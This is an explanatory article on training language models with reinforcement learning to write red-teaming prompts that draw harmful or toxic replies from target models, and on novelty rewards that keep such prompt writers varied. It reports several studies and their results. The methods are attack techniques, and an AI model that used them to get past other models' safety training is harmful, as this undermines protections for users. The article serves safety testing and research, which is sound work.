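# Rewarding novel prompts to find new behaviours in AI models

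## Background: searching a model with a trained prompt writer

A large language model accepts almost any text as input, so its developers can test only a small fraction of what users may ask of it. For a long time people wrote the tests by hand. They wrote benchmark questions to measure abilities, and they looked for failures through red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour before the public does. Hand-written tests cover only what their writers think of. Since 2022 researchers have also used reinforcement learning to train one language model to write test prompts for another. Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a system tries things, receives a numerical score for each, and shifts towards whatever scored well.

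In such training, the model that writes the prompts tends to find something that works and then repeat it. One way to counter this is to add a novelty reward, which is higher for prompts, tasks or responses unlike earlier ones, in the hope of finding abilities and failures that nobody thought to test for. Most published experiments come from safety testing, where the aim is to elicit offensive or harmful replies.

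### The training loop

To search the behaviour of a target model, researchers train a second model, the prompt writer, to produce text for it. In each pass of the training loop, the prompt writer receives a short instruction and writes a prompt, the target responds, and a grader scores the response. In the original version, described in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), the grader could be anything from a trained classifier to a few lines of code that look for a social security number. The training algorithm then adjusts the prompt writer so that prompts like the high-scoring ones become more likely, and the loop starts again. The loop uses only the text of the target's responses, so it doesn't require access to the target's internals.

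In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning the prompt writer is a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability. Its actions are tokens (words or pieces of words), and the token probabilities together give every possible prompt a probability. The grader's score is the reward. Training aims at the highest expected reward, which is the average score over the prompts the writer would produce:

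$$J(\pi)=\sum_x \pi(x)\,R(x)$$

Here $\pi(x)$ is the probability of prompt $x$, and $R(x)$ is the average score of the target's responses to it. With a pass/fail grader, $J$ is the expected success rate, the share of prompts whose responses the grader judges to show the behaviour sought.

Most systems of this kind use a policy-gradient method, which samples a batch of prompts, scores them, and raises the probability of every token in the prompts that beat some baseline, while lowering it for the others. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) usually takes its baseline from a second network that predicts the reward. It also limits each step. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction, often 20%, in the direction that improves the objective, moving it further brings no more improvement. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps the limit but doesn't use the second network.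 Instead, the writer produces a group of prompts for the same request, and each prompt's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 prompts out of 16 succeed, each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all 16 succeed, or none does, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update.

There is usually one more term. A writer that follows the reward alone can drift into gibberish that happens to trip the grader, so designers keep a frozen reference model, typically the writer as it was before training, and subtract a penalty for departing from it. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over text the writer produces, of the logarithm of the writer's probability divided by the reference model's. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming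 for Large Language Models*, write the usual objective as

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[R(y)-\beta\, D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

where $y$ is the target's response and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

### The 2022 experiment

Perez and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, built the loop to test a chatbot version of Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They worried about failures that developers don't foresee. In 2016, for example, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after users steered it into posting racist and sexual tweets. The company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had not anticipated this one.

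The researchers first gave an ordinary Gopher model, with no extra training, only the opening of a list of questions to ask someone. It wrote half a million questions, and the grader judged 3.7% of the chatbot's replies offensive, 18,444 in all. The researchers then trained the writer, first on the questions that had drawn offensive replies and then by advantage actor-critic, an older policy-gradient method. With the weakest of three drift penalties, over 40% of the writer's questions drew offensive replies. But 78% of its questions now contained the word "invisible", because it had converged on asking the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it.

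With the strongest of the three penalties, the questions were about as varied, and about as hard for the chatbot, as those written by paid human adversaries. The experimenters could therefore get more variety by accepting a lower success rate. They trained the prompt writer to elicit one fixed kind of failure, offensive language, and did not reward it for novelty.

The untrained writer's broad set of questions was useful even though most of them failed. When the team searched the chatbot's replies to those same half-million questions for copied text, they found 1,709 that repeated at least 13 consecutive words of training data, though nobody had designed the questions to elicit copying. Breadth also matters when a search provokes no harm. Such a result is evidence of low risk only for the kinds of prompts tried, as Perez and colleagues point out, so a thousand versions of one question provide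 little evidence.

### Why a reward for success narrows the search

$J$ is a weighted average of the prompts' success rates, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. If one prompt succeeds 90% of the time and another 80%, moving any probability from the weaker prompt to the stronger one raises $J$, and $J$ is highest when the writer produces only its best prompt. This is true even if the 80% prompt exposes an entirely different weakness in the target, because $J$ has no term for such differences. Researchers call the result mode collapse, meaning that a trained model's output narrows to a few high-reward patterns.

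Hong and colleagues identify two separate problems. Training reinforces the few prompts that have already worked, and neither the reward nor the drift penalty encourages the writer to produce new ones. Adding randomness is therefore not enough, because the writer can still choose randomly among a small set of old prompts.

What if several prompts work equally well? $J$ is then indifferent between them, and one might expect the writer to keep them all. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show why it need not. They strip the problem down to a choice among separate outcomes, each with its own adjustable probability, and follow the exact gradient of the expected reward. For any two outcomes $i$ and $j$,

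$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

where $a$ is an outcome's reward minus the current average. Each outcome's own probability multiplies its update. Suppose two prompts always succeed, the writer produces one of them 20% of the time and the other 10%, and everything else fails. The average reward is 0.3, so both prompts have an advantage of 0.7, but their updates are 0.14 and 0.07. The commoner prompt pulls ahead simply because it was commoner to begin with.

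Sinha and colleagues call the collapse inevitable, which is probably too strong for a real prompt writer. In the same equation, the advantages of the two good prompts shrink towards zero as failures disappear, so the drift slows as the writer becomes reliable. Training a language model on one prompt also changes the probability of similar prompts. The direction of the drift is fairly certain, but how far it goes in practice needs to be measured.

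Could the drift penalty hold it back? Published answers look contradictory at first. The policy that maximises reward minus penalty has a known form,

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

with $Z$ the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this formula that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every output that the reference model could produce keeps some probability. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* reaches nearly the opposite verdict: under common settings, such as a weak penalty with equal rewards, the ideal policy tends to be concentrated itself.

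Both can be right, because "some probability" may be almost zero. With $\beta=0.05$ and two prompts whose expected rewards are 0.9 and 0.4, the ideal policy multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and a search of ordinary size would never turn up the weaker one again. When two rewards are equal, the exponentials cancel and the ratio stays the same as in the reference model. A prompt that works but that the reference model would hardly ever write therefore stays rare after training, which is the damaging case for anyone looking for surprises.

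A stronger penalty also has drawbacks. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that output diversity keeps falling without the penalty, and that when the starting model is reasonably capable, the penalty preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy. Hong and colleagues similarly object that a strong penalty ties a prompt writer to a reference model that may be bad at finding failures. These problems also arise outside safety testing. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note that when developers train models on problems with checkable answers, accuracy on a single attempt improves, but the chance of solving a problem in several attempts often falls.

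### Measuring the narrowing

To say how much variety a writer has lost, one needs a distance between prompts. The usual tool is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text. A separate neural network computes it, and its makers train that network so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. Cosine similarity compares two embeddings $u$ and $v$ by the angle between them,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

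which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Cosine distance is one minus this.

In November 2026, Chris Tava of Microsoft used that distance to track the narrowing after each update. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) describes the experiment, which aimed to replicate a finding from *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) that GRPO tends to narrow a prompt writer's output and that token-level fixes do not restore the variety.

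The prompt writer was Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model, and the target was the smaller Phi-4-mini. For each update, the writer produced 16 prompts for each of 96 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set. A classifier marked each response as a success or a failure. This mark was the only reward, though the training objective also included a weak drift penalty. After every two writer updates, Tava briefly trained the target to refuse the prompts that had just worked. Tava ran this three times, with 24 writer updates and 12 target updates in each run. To track variety, Tava sampled eight prompts for each of 26 other AdvBench requests, averaged the cosine distance between prompts for the same request, and divided by the figure for the untrained writer, so a value of 1 means the prompts are as varied as they were before training.

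| Run | Variety at the final check | Variety, comparing prompts of similar length | Success rate of the first prompt, untrained → final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.04 → 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.00 → 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.00 → 0.77 |

Variety fell by 37% to 39% in all three runs, while success rose by 0.58 to 0.81. In Runs 1 and 2, variety rose before it fell. It climbed to 1.41 in Run 1 and stayed above its starting level for eight updates, and it reached 1.66 after the second update in Run 2. If those two runs had been stopped early, training would have appeared to make the prompt writer more varied.

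Some of the loss comes from prompt length. Longer prompts lay closer together even before training, and in two of the runs the prompts roughly doubled in length. Among prompts of similar length, the loss is nearer 30%. The uncertainty intervals then include losses below 25%, the threshold Tava had set in advance for a real reduction, but still exclude zero. Tava also decided to end the training after seeing checkpoints at which all three runs had passed that threshold, so the intervals make the result look somewhat stronger than it is. The evidence comes from one pair of models and one set of 26 requests, and no human checked the grader. Still, the three runs used different random seeds and ended within 0.02 of each other.

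One tactic displacing the rest does not fully explain the narrowing. When the successful prompts were sorted automatically into seven families of tactics, one family grew from none of the untrained writer's 20 successes to 63% of the successes in the last three updates, pooled across runs. But Run 3 lost as much variety as the other runs, even though it ended with four families each above 15%.

A follow-up paper examined why prompt writers lose variety. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) tested whether one cause was the target learning to refuse, which may leave fewer prompts that work. A writer facing a frozen target lost variety sooner than one facing a changing target, scoring 0.50 after 12 updates compared with 0.89. After 24 updates, their scores were close, at 0.52 and 0.55 respectively, while a third writer trained at half the learning rate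 scored 0.71. Updating the target or taking smaller steps delayed the loss of variety but didn't prevent it.

The records point instead to the step from the grader's score to the writer's next update. Tava checked the 72 writer updates of the earlier runs and found that in every one, including the first, the successful prompts lay closer together than the full set of valid prompts. In the new runs, over updates 2 to 12, a prompt was 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed if its nearest neighbour in the previous round had succeeded than if that neighbour had failed. Some patterns therefore succeed more often than others, and a reward for success alone leads the writer towards them.

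A prompt writer can come to use one opening for most of its prompts even when that opening is only slightly more successful than others. Late in the run with a changing target, more than 80% of the writer's prompts began with the same four words. Those prompts succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 52% for the rest.

The variety of the prompts for a given request, measured by shared three-word sequences, hardly changed in any of the runs. The writer kept varying its wording while the embeddings of its prompts became more similar, which matters for anyone designing a novelty reward.

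Tava states the gaps in this account. Each condition had a single run, and two runs with identical settings already differed by 0.16 after two updates. The neighbour effect is an association and may reflect the classifier's preferences as much as the target's weaknesses. Most importantly, no run changed the reward, so it remained untested in this setting whether rewarding difference would maintain variety at the same success rate.

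### A remedy from exploration research

Reinforcement learning had this problem long before anyone applied it to language models. An agent that learns a video game from points alone may never leave the first room, because the next reward is several rooms away. The common solution is an intrinsic reward, which depends only on what the agent has observed, not on its score in the task. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, credits the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber with the first formal methods for this kind of artificial curiosity.

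The simplest intrinsic reward is based on visit counts. A bonus proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of times the agent has visited a state, falls to half its first value by the fourth visit. Counts are useless when states almost never repeat, as with game screen images or free text. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) replaced them with pseudo-counts, calculated from how much a probability model's estimate for a state rises after one more observation of it. Their agent learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms in the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which most earlier agents had scored close to zero.

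Another signal is prediction error. The agent predicts what will happen next and gets a reward when its prediction is wrong, which Bellemare and colleagues summarise as "explore what surprises you". Pure noise never stops being surprising, so many versions instead reward learning progress, which is the drop in error after a new observation.

Novelty search goes furthest. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, then at the University of Central Florida, proposed it in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008), on the ground that an objective can deceive: the steps that lead to a hard goal may look at first like steps away from it. Their method keeps an archive of past behaviours and scores a new one, $x$, by its average distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours $\mu_i$, a measure that *NOVELEAT*, a later paper on combining it with ordinary objectives, gives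 as

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}\text{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

Novelty search does not reward success. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, found that it still clearly outperformed a search that pursued the objective, in steering through mazes and in making a simulated two-legged body walk.

Novelty alone is not a suitable reward for a prompt writer, because most strings of text that differ from everything before them are gibberish. Hong and colleagues therefore kept the reward for success and the drift penalty, and added novelty terms. It is also less obvious how to measure novelty in prompts than in a maze, where one can compare the places where the robot ends up. Prompts can differ in their wording, the task they set, the tactic they use or the response they get from the target, and a writer rewarded for varying one of these can keep the others the same.

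## Novelty as distance from earlier prompts

Hong and colleagues measured novelty in the text of the prompts. Their method, curiosity-driven red teaming, trains a prompt writer and keeps an archive of every prompt the writer produces during training. The less a new prompt resembles those in the archive, the higher its reward. The method looks for one fixed kind of failure, toxic replies. Several later novelty rewards borrow its formulas or try to correct them.

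### The objective, term by term

Let $z$ be the instruction the writer receives, $x$ the prompt it produces and $y$ the target's response. Training then aims at

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(y)-\beta D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\lambda_E\log\pi(x|z)+\lambda_B B_{\text{SelfBLEU}}(x)+\lambda_C B_{\text{Cos}}(x)\big]$$

The first term is a hate-speech classifier's estimate of the probability that the response is toxic, so a response rated 0.9 gets three times the reward of one rated 0.3. The second term is the usual drift penalty, with a weight of only 0.001.

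The third is an entropy bonus. It is larger for prompts that the writer would rarely produce, which pushes the writer towards more random output. For example, if the writer gave each token in a 20-token prompt a probability of one half, the bonus is 20 × log 2, or 13.9. Hong and colleagues chose a weight of 0.01, so this adds 0.14 to the reward.

The bonus also loosens the reference model's hold on the writer. If one leaves out the novelty terms, the ideal policy becomes

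$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)^{\beta/(\beta+\lambda_E)}\,e^{R(x)/(\beta+\lambda_E)}$$

With the published weights, the exponent on the reference model is 1/11. Suppose two prompts work equally well, but the reference model writes one of them a million times less often. Under the ideal policy, that prompt is only about 3.5 times rarer, whereas with the drift penalty alone it would still be a million times rarer. Prompts that work slightly less well gain little, though. If two prompts differ only in expected reward, by 0.1, the ideal policy writes the better one almost 9,000 times as often.

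The entropy bonus doesn't take earlier prompts into account either. A writer that picks at random among 100 working prompts has an entropy of log 100, about 4.6, even after it has repeated them to produce 100,000 prompts. The last two terms of the objective compare each prompt with the archive, so a prompt gets a lower reward once the archive contains a copy of it, and the writer has to find different prompts to keep its reward up.

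$B_{\text{SelfBLEU}}$ compares wording. BLEU is a score from machine translation that measures how many of a text's word sequences also occur in a set of reference texts, and SelfBLEU uses a model's own earlier output as the references. If the archive contains "name a city in northern France", then the new prompt "name a river in northern France" repeats three of its five two-word sequences and one of its four three-word sequences. The novelty reward is the negative of the SelfBLEU score, computed over several sequence lengths. A reworded prompt can easily score as novel even if its meaning is almost the same. For example, "Which rivers flow through the north of France?" shares no two-word sequence with either prompt.

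$B_{\text{Cos}}$ is there to catch such cases. It compares embeddings, and in standard notation, with $\phi(x)$ for the embedding of $x$ and $\mathcal X$ for the archive, it is minus the average cosine similarity to everything stored:

$$B_{\text{Cos}}(x)=-\frac{1}{|\mathcal X|}\sum_{x'\in\mathcal X}\frac{\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')}{\|\phi(x)\|\,\|\phi(x')\|}$$

### Results on small models

The experiments are now mostly of historical interest. GPT-2, with 137 million parameters, wrote the prompts. In one task, it added a few words to the opening of a film review, and another GPT-2 model continued the text. In the other, it read three ordinary instructions and wrote a fourth, which went to GPT2-alpaca or Dolly-v2-7B, two early models trained to follow instructions. Hong and colleagues ran each method with three random seeds, producing 100,000 prompts in the first task and 40,000 in the second.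 For the instruction task, they also subtracted a penalty for gibberish from the reward.

On film reviews, the curiosity reward drew about as many toxic replies as plain reinforcement learning, from a more varied set of prompts. On instructions, the prompts were again more varied and also drew more toxic replies, which surprised the team. They guess that prompts which provoke an instruction-following model are harder to find, so a prompt-writing model that explores has an advantage. Some prompts that worked on Dolly were unfinished sentences, which the model tended to continue instead of treating as instructions. The team also counted 196 prompts that drew replies its classifier labelled toxic from LLaMA-2, a chat model trained to avoid such replies.

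Hong and colleagues tested whether simpler changes could match the curiosity method. They raised the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choice of each token more random, from 0.7 up to 2.0. This increased variety, but to a level well below the curiosity method's. A heavier drift penalty also increased variety but lowered success, and no penalty setting matched the curiosity method on both variety and success.

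They then added the terms one at a time. The entropy bonus alone slightly raised success and the spread of the embeddings, but it did not change variety as measured by word overlap. Adding the SelfBLEU reward improved both measures of variety, and all three terms together gave the most variety. Raising the weight of the entropy bonus from 0.01 to 1 considerably reduced success.

The two measures of variety in these comparisons, SelfBLEU and embedding distance, are also what the writer was rewarded for, so some improvement in them was to be expected. *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with GPT2-alpaca as both writer and target, and included measures that neither reward uses directly. Plain reinforcement learning succeeded 88.5% of the time and the curiosity method 86.8%. The share of three-word sequences in their prompts that were distinct was 6.5% under plain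 reinforcement learning and 44.4% under the curiosity method. A difference that large is hard to attribute to the choice of measure, but it concerns only the text of the prompts, and new text need not expose new behaviour.

With the default weights, the method's success rate fell sharply when Zhao and colleagues used it against two stronger targets, Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, though its prompts stayed fairly varied. The novelty terms still reward different prompts when successes are rare, so giving them a fixed weight can favour varied prompts that fail.

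### Sums, means and nearest neighbours

The embedding term combines thousands of similarities into one number, and how it does so determines what the writer learns. The original paper is ambiguous about this step. Its printed formula has no $1/|\mathcal X|$, so it is a sum rather than an average, and it divides by the squares of the embeddings' lengths.

The squares make no difference if every embedding has length 1, as in *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), a paper on creative writing that uses the standard formula. Otherwise, doubling the length of a prompt's embedding would halve its apparent similarity to everything else. The missing division matters more, because with 40,000 prompts in the archive and an average similarity of 0.3, the sum is 12,000, and a success reward of at most 1 would be negligible beside it. An appendix to the original paper describes the novelty terms as "bounded between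 [0,1]", which is consistent with a mean but not with a sum that grows with the archive. Zhao and colleagues also describe the term as an average.

Reimplementations use different versions of the formula. *TriPlay-RL* (2026), which trains an attacker, a defender and a grader together, reprints both the sum and the squared lengths but calls the result an average. *RedRFT* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a set of comparable implementations of such methods, uses a plain dot product, summed over prompts sampled from the archive.

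Even the corrected mean has a serious flaw, which a two-dimensional example can show. Suppose every embedding is an arrow of length 1, and the archive holds four prompts with arrows at 0, 10, 20 and 100 degrees. The writer can either repeat the 100-degree prompt exactly or write a new one at 45 degrees.

The cosines between the repeat and the four stored prompts are −0.17, 0, 0.17 and 1, which sum to 1.00. For the fresh prompt they are 0.71, 0.82, 0.91 and 0.57, which sum to 3.01.

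| Novelty score | Exact repeat at 100° | Fresh prompt at 45° | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus the sum of similarities | −1.00 | −3.01 | Repeat |
| Minus the mean similarity | −0.25 | −0.75 | Repeat |
| Distance to the nearest neighbour | 0 | 0.09 | Fresh |
| Mean distance to the two nearest | 0.41 | 0.14 | Repeat |

Under the sum and the mean, the writer scores better by copying an old prompt word for word than by writing a new one. This is because the copy is far from the cluster at 0 to 20 degrees, and its exact match with one stored prompt is only one of four entries.

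If embeddings have length 1, the sum of the cosines between a new prompt and all stored prompts equals the dot product of the new prompt's embedding with the sum of the stored embeddings. The reward therefore depends only on the new prompt's angle from the archive's average direction, and it increases with that angle. It contains no information about where the archive has gaps. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026), which scores the originality of machine-learning code, lists the mean distance to earlier attempts and the distance to their centre as separate measures. With embeddings of length 1, the two rank any set of candidates in the same order.

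Each new prompt also shifts the average direction less as the archive grows. In the example, the repeat scores higher than the fresh prompt until the archive holds six copies of the repeat. With 1,000 stored prompts at each of the three crowded angles, it would take more than 5,700 copies for the repeat to lose its lead. Zhao and colleagues observed something similar in training, where the average embedding of the curiosity method's prompts moved mainly in one direction. They describe the writer as repeating outliers.

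Their remedy is to average over only the $k$ most similar stored prompts, with $k=16$. This is close to the novelty search formula, using cosine distance. It doesn't stop repetition at once. In the last row of the table, where $k=2$, the repeat still scores highest because its second-nearest neighbour is far away. Once the archive holds two copies, a further repeat scores zero. In general, a repeated outlier gets no novelty reward once the archive holds $k$ copies of it, however large the archive is. The word-overlap term already had this property, as Zhao and colleagues note, because BLEU matches each word sequence against the whole archive, so one similar prompt is enough to lower the reward.

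They tested different values of $k$ within their method, which also changes how the objective accounts for success. The last column below is a scaled Vendi score, an estimate of how many prompts in a set are effectively distinct in meaning.

| Stored prompts compared | Success rate | Word-overlap variety | Mean cosine distance | Effectively distinct prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.692 | 0.792 | 0.411 | 0.117 |
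| 16 nearest | 0.686 | 0.834 | 0.391 | 0.123 |
| Nearest only | 0.682 | 0.837 | 0.388 | 0.113 |

Comparing each new prompt with the whole archive gives the highest mean distance, which that version maximises, and the lowest variety as measured by word overlap. Scores in the last column differ by at most 0.01, and two of the versions vary by about that much across the three seeds, so the evidence for using 16 neighbours rather than one is weak.

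A second test used the 16 nearest neighbours in the original curiosity method. The score for effectively distinct prompts rose from 0.083 to 0.102, and mean distance rose from 0.355 to 0.387. The two versions weighted success differently, but their success rates were similar, at 44% and 48%. These gains are modest, and the geometric argument is a stronger reason not to average over all earlier prompts.

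Nearest neighbours are not always the best choice. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) compares three novelty bonuses for a small model that learns to solve mathematics problems. One is random network distillation, in which a network learns to reproduce the output of a second network whose random weights never change. The first network's error is the novelty score, because it stays large for inputs unlike those the network has trained on.

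Another measure of novelty is an elliptical bonus, which is low in directions where many earlier embeddings point. An embedding of length 1 with $N$ exact copies in an otherwise empty archive gets a bonus of $1/\sqrt{N+1}$, so the measure works much like a bonus based on visit counts, but for continuous data. It can still favour an outlier. In the four-prompt example, the repeat scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.57.

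Averaged over five sets of test problems, accuracy was 48.9% with random network distillation, 48.1% with the elliptical bonus and 47.4% with the 16-nearest-neighbour bonus. Ordinary training for four times as many steps reached 47.3%, so in this setting the nearest-neighbour bonus was barely better than longer training. These results are for solving mathematics problems, and the ranking might be different for writing test prompts.

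### What goes into the archive

Hong and colleagues store everything the writer produces. *TriPlay-RL* compares new prompts only with earlier successes, so repeating a failed prompt doesn't lower its novelty score, and only the reward for success discourages it. In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, the nearest-neighbour version keeps the 4,096 most recent correct answers, and a solution can count as new again once it is no longer stored. *One Model, Many Modes* measures novelty as the distance to the closest response of the unmodified base model. If this were used as a training reward, a model could keep earning the full novelty score by repeating one response the base model never gives. The paper reports variety among the responses separately.

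A growing archive also makes novelty scores from different points in training hard to compare. Earlier work judged methods by the novelty rewards logged during training. Zheng and colleagues warn against this because each prompt was scored against an archive of a different size. Under nearest-neighbour distance, the same prompt can never score higher as the archive grows, so rewards may fall over time for that reason alone. They instead recalculate every score against the complete archive at the end of training and exclude gibberish.

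Their own score is the negative logarithm of the estimated density of prompts around the new one. They estimate that density from the prompt's nearest neighbours, so the score rises as those neighbours lie further away. Using this score as a training reward beat both the curiosity method and *DiveR-CT* by a wide margin. However, the evaluation metric multiplied toxicity by this same density score, and GPT-2 was both the model writing the prompts and the model being tested.

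### Attraction to noise

Like prediction-error rewards, novelty rewards for text favour noise. A random string shares no word sequences with earlier prompts, and its embedding may be far from theirs.

The success term in the curiosity objective gives some protection against nonsense, because most nonsense draws no toxic reply. The drift penalty is too weak to help much. On the instruction task, Hong and colleagues used a public classifier to estimate the probability that a text is gibberish, and subtracted it from the reward. Under every method, the writer soon learned to produce text that passed the classifier. The classifier's definition of gibberish ranges from random letters to ungrammatical sentences, so the penalty probably also steers the writer away from the clumsy but meaningful requests that real users type.

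One of the more general remedies Belikov reviews is to train a model to guess an agent's action from what the agent saw before and after it, and to measure novelty only in the features this model uses. Those features tend to leave out whatever the agent can't influence. That would filter out random images on a screen, and perhaps random variation in a target's responses, but not gibberish prompts, because the writer controls every letter of them.

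Rewarding learning progress looks more suitable, because a model that predicts text soon stops improving on random strings, and the reward for reading more of them disappears. A related idea, information gain, rewards an observation for how much it reveals about the state of the world and ignores uncertainty that no knowledge could remove. Belikov points out that an agent could still collect this reward forever by throwing a fair die, since each throw reveals log 6 (about 1.79) nats of information.

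### Novelty that keeps its value when variety falls

Another fault comes from how training algorithms rescale rewards. Suppose four prompts in a batch have novelty scores of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Later, the writer's prompts have become less varied, and a batch of four scores 0.004, 0.003, 0.002 and 0.001. Rescaling gives the same four values as before. According to Belikov, the normalised reward keeps ranking the prompts within each batch but does not reflect the decline in absolute diversity.

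GRPO rescales in this way within each group of prompts. If every prompt in a group succeeds, only small differences in novelty remain, and the rescaling amplifies them into a full-strength training signal. If only some succeed, the novelty scores change the group's mean and spread, which distorts the signal for success.

*ExTra* (2026), a method for training models on tasks with right and wrong answers, therefore normalises the task reward before adding the novelty bonus. In the narrowed batch above, the bonuses would stay at 0.001 to 0.004, too small to matter, as they should be. *ExTra* also gives the bonus only to correct answers, which removes the incentive to produce nonsense.

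Yardımcı (2026), in *Venture*, tried another remedy on simulated robots. The novelty signal is the error from random network distillation, which the program compares with a running average and standard deviation instead of the current batch. A cap on the error keeps a single extreme value from distorting these statistics. The bonus's weight is fixed at the start of training so that the novelty bonus for an average episode is a tenth of the reward for one success.

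The starting values of the running mean and variance mattered a great deal. In a replay of 900 stored episodes, novelty settled at 0.08 to 0.09 of the reward for a success when they were initialised from the first batch. When they started at zero and one, novelty averaged 2.3 to 2.9 times that reward. The running mean and variance also follow the recent past, so a slow decline in absolute novelty still gets rescaled after a delay. Yardımcı accepts this deliberately, because a robot's surroundings keep changing and a faster solution may exist even for a task it has mastered.

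The first two training runs, one with the novelty reward and one without, gave no sign that the reward helps with unsolved tasks. On 65 tasks that the robot had never completed in ten attempts each, it succeeded in 3 of 1,156 training episodes with the reward and in 5 of 1,106 without it. If the robot reaches more unfamiliar states in further runs but still doesn't solve these tasks, Yardımcı plans to reward learning progress instead.

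## Combining novelty with a test of success

A designer who rewards both success and novelty has to combine the two scores into one training signal, and the method they choose determines which prompts the writer gives up.

Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1 and the writer can choose among three prompts. Prompt A nearly always works but closely resembles earlier prompts, so it scores 0.9 for success and 0.1 for novelty. Prompt B is very new but mostly fails, so it scores 0.1 for success and 0.9 for novelty. Prompt C scores 0.6 on both.

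| Training signal | A | B | C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success + novelty | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | C |
| Success + 2 × novelty | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.8 | B |
| Success × novelty | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.36 | C |
| Novelty, if success is at least 0.5 | 0.1 | ruled out | 0.6 | C |

Hong and colleagues use a weighted sum, in which a fixed amount of extra novelty makes up for a given drop in success. C has the highest total when the weight on novelty is between 0.6 and about 1.67. Below that range, the writer scores highest by repeating A, and above it, B wins even though it mostly fails. Multiplying novelty by success gives B very little reward for its novelty, because B mostly fails. A threshold gives no extra reward for success above the required level, so A gains nothing from being more reliable than C.

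The right weight for a sum also depends on the target. If a more resistant target cuts every success score to a third of its value, B has the highest plain sum, with 0.93 against 0.80 for C. C still has the highest product, because dividing every success score by three doesn't change the order of the products. No prompt meets a success threshold of 0.5 any more.

### Requiring a level of success

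Zhao and colleagues encountered the weighting problem when they tried to tune the curiosity method to particular success rates. Lowering the weight on success from 1 to 0.4 reduced the success rate from 87% to 69%, and lowering it to 0.3 reduced the rate to 44%. The success rate also depended on the novelty formula. With the weight at 0.4, comparing prompts with their 16 nearest neighbours instead of the whole archive reduced the rate from 69% to 48%.

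Their own method, *DiveR-CT*, fixes the level of success and lets the weight adjust. In the notation used above, it aims at

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\beta\log\tfrac{\pi(x|z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x|z)}-\lambda_E\log\pi(x|z)+B_{\text{SelfBLEU}}(x)+B_{16}(x)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[R(y)]\ge d$$

The success score $R(y)$ only has to reach the threshold $d$, and a second constraint sets a threshold for fluency. The quantity to maximise keeps the other terms of the curiosity objective, but $B_{16}$ now compares a prompt only with its 16 nearest neighbours.

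To enforce the threshold $d$, the algorithm adds $\mu\,(R(y)-d)$ to the reward. The weight $\mu$ starts at 1 and can reach at most 10. It rises while average success is below the threshold and falls while success is above it. The reward is therefore still a weighted sum at any given moment, but the algorithm adjusts the weight automatically during training.

The constraint applies to average success and not to each prompt, so B can return. A writer that produces C 80% of the time and B 20% of the time has an average success of 0.5 and an average novelty of 0.66, which is better than C alone. With this mix, $\mu$ is 0.6 and B and C have the same reward. If $\mu$ rises slightly, C has the higher reward, so the writer shifts towards C, success exceeds the threshold and $\mu$ falls again. If $\mu$ falls slightly below 0.6, the writer shifts towards B and success falls sharply.

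Zhao and colleagues saw the success rate rise and fall around the threshold. They think this helps, because each drop lets the prompt-writing model move away from a set of prompts it has settled on. A search can tolerate such drops more easily than a deployed system can, because the search's main product is the collection of prompts rather than the trained model.

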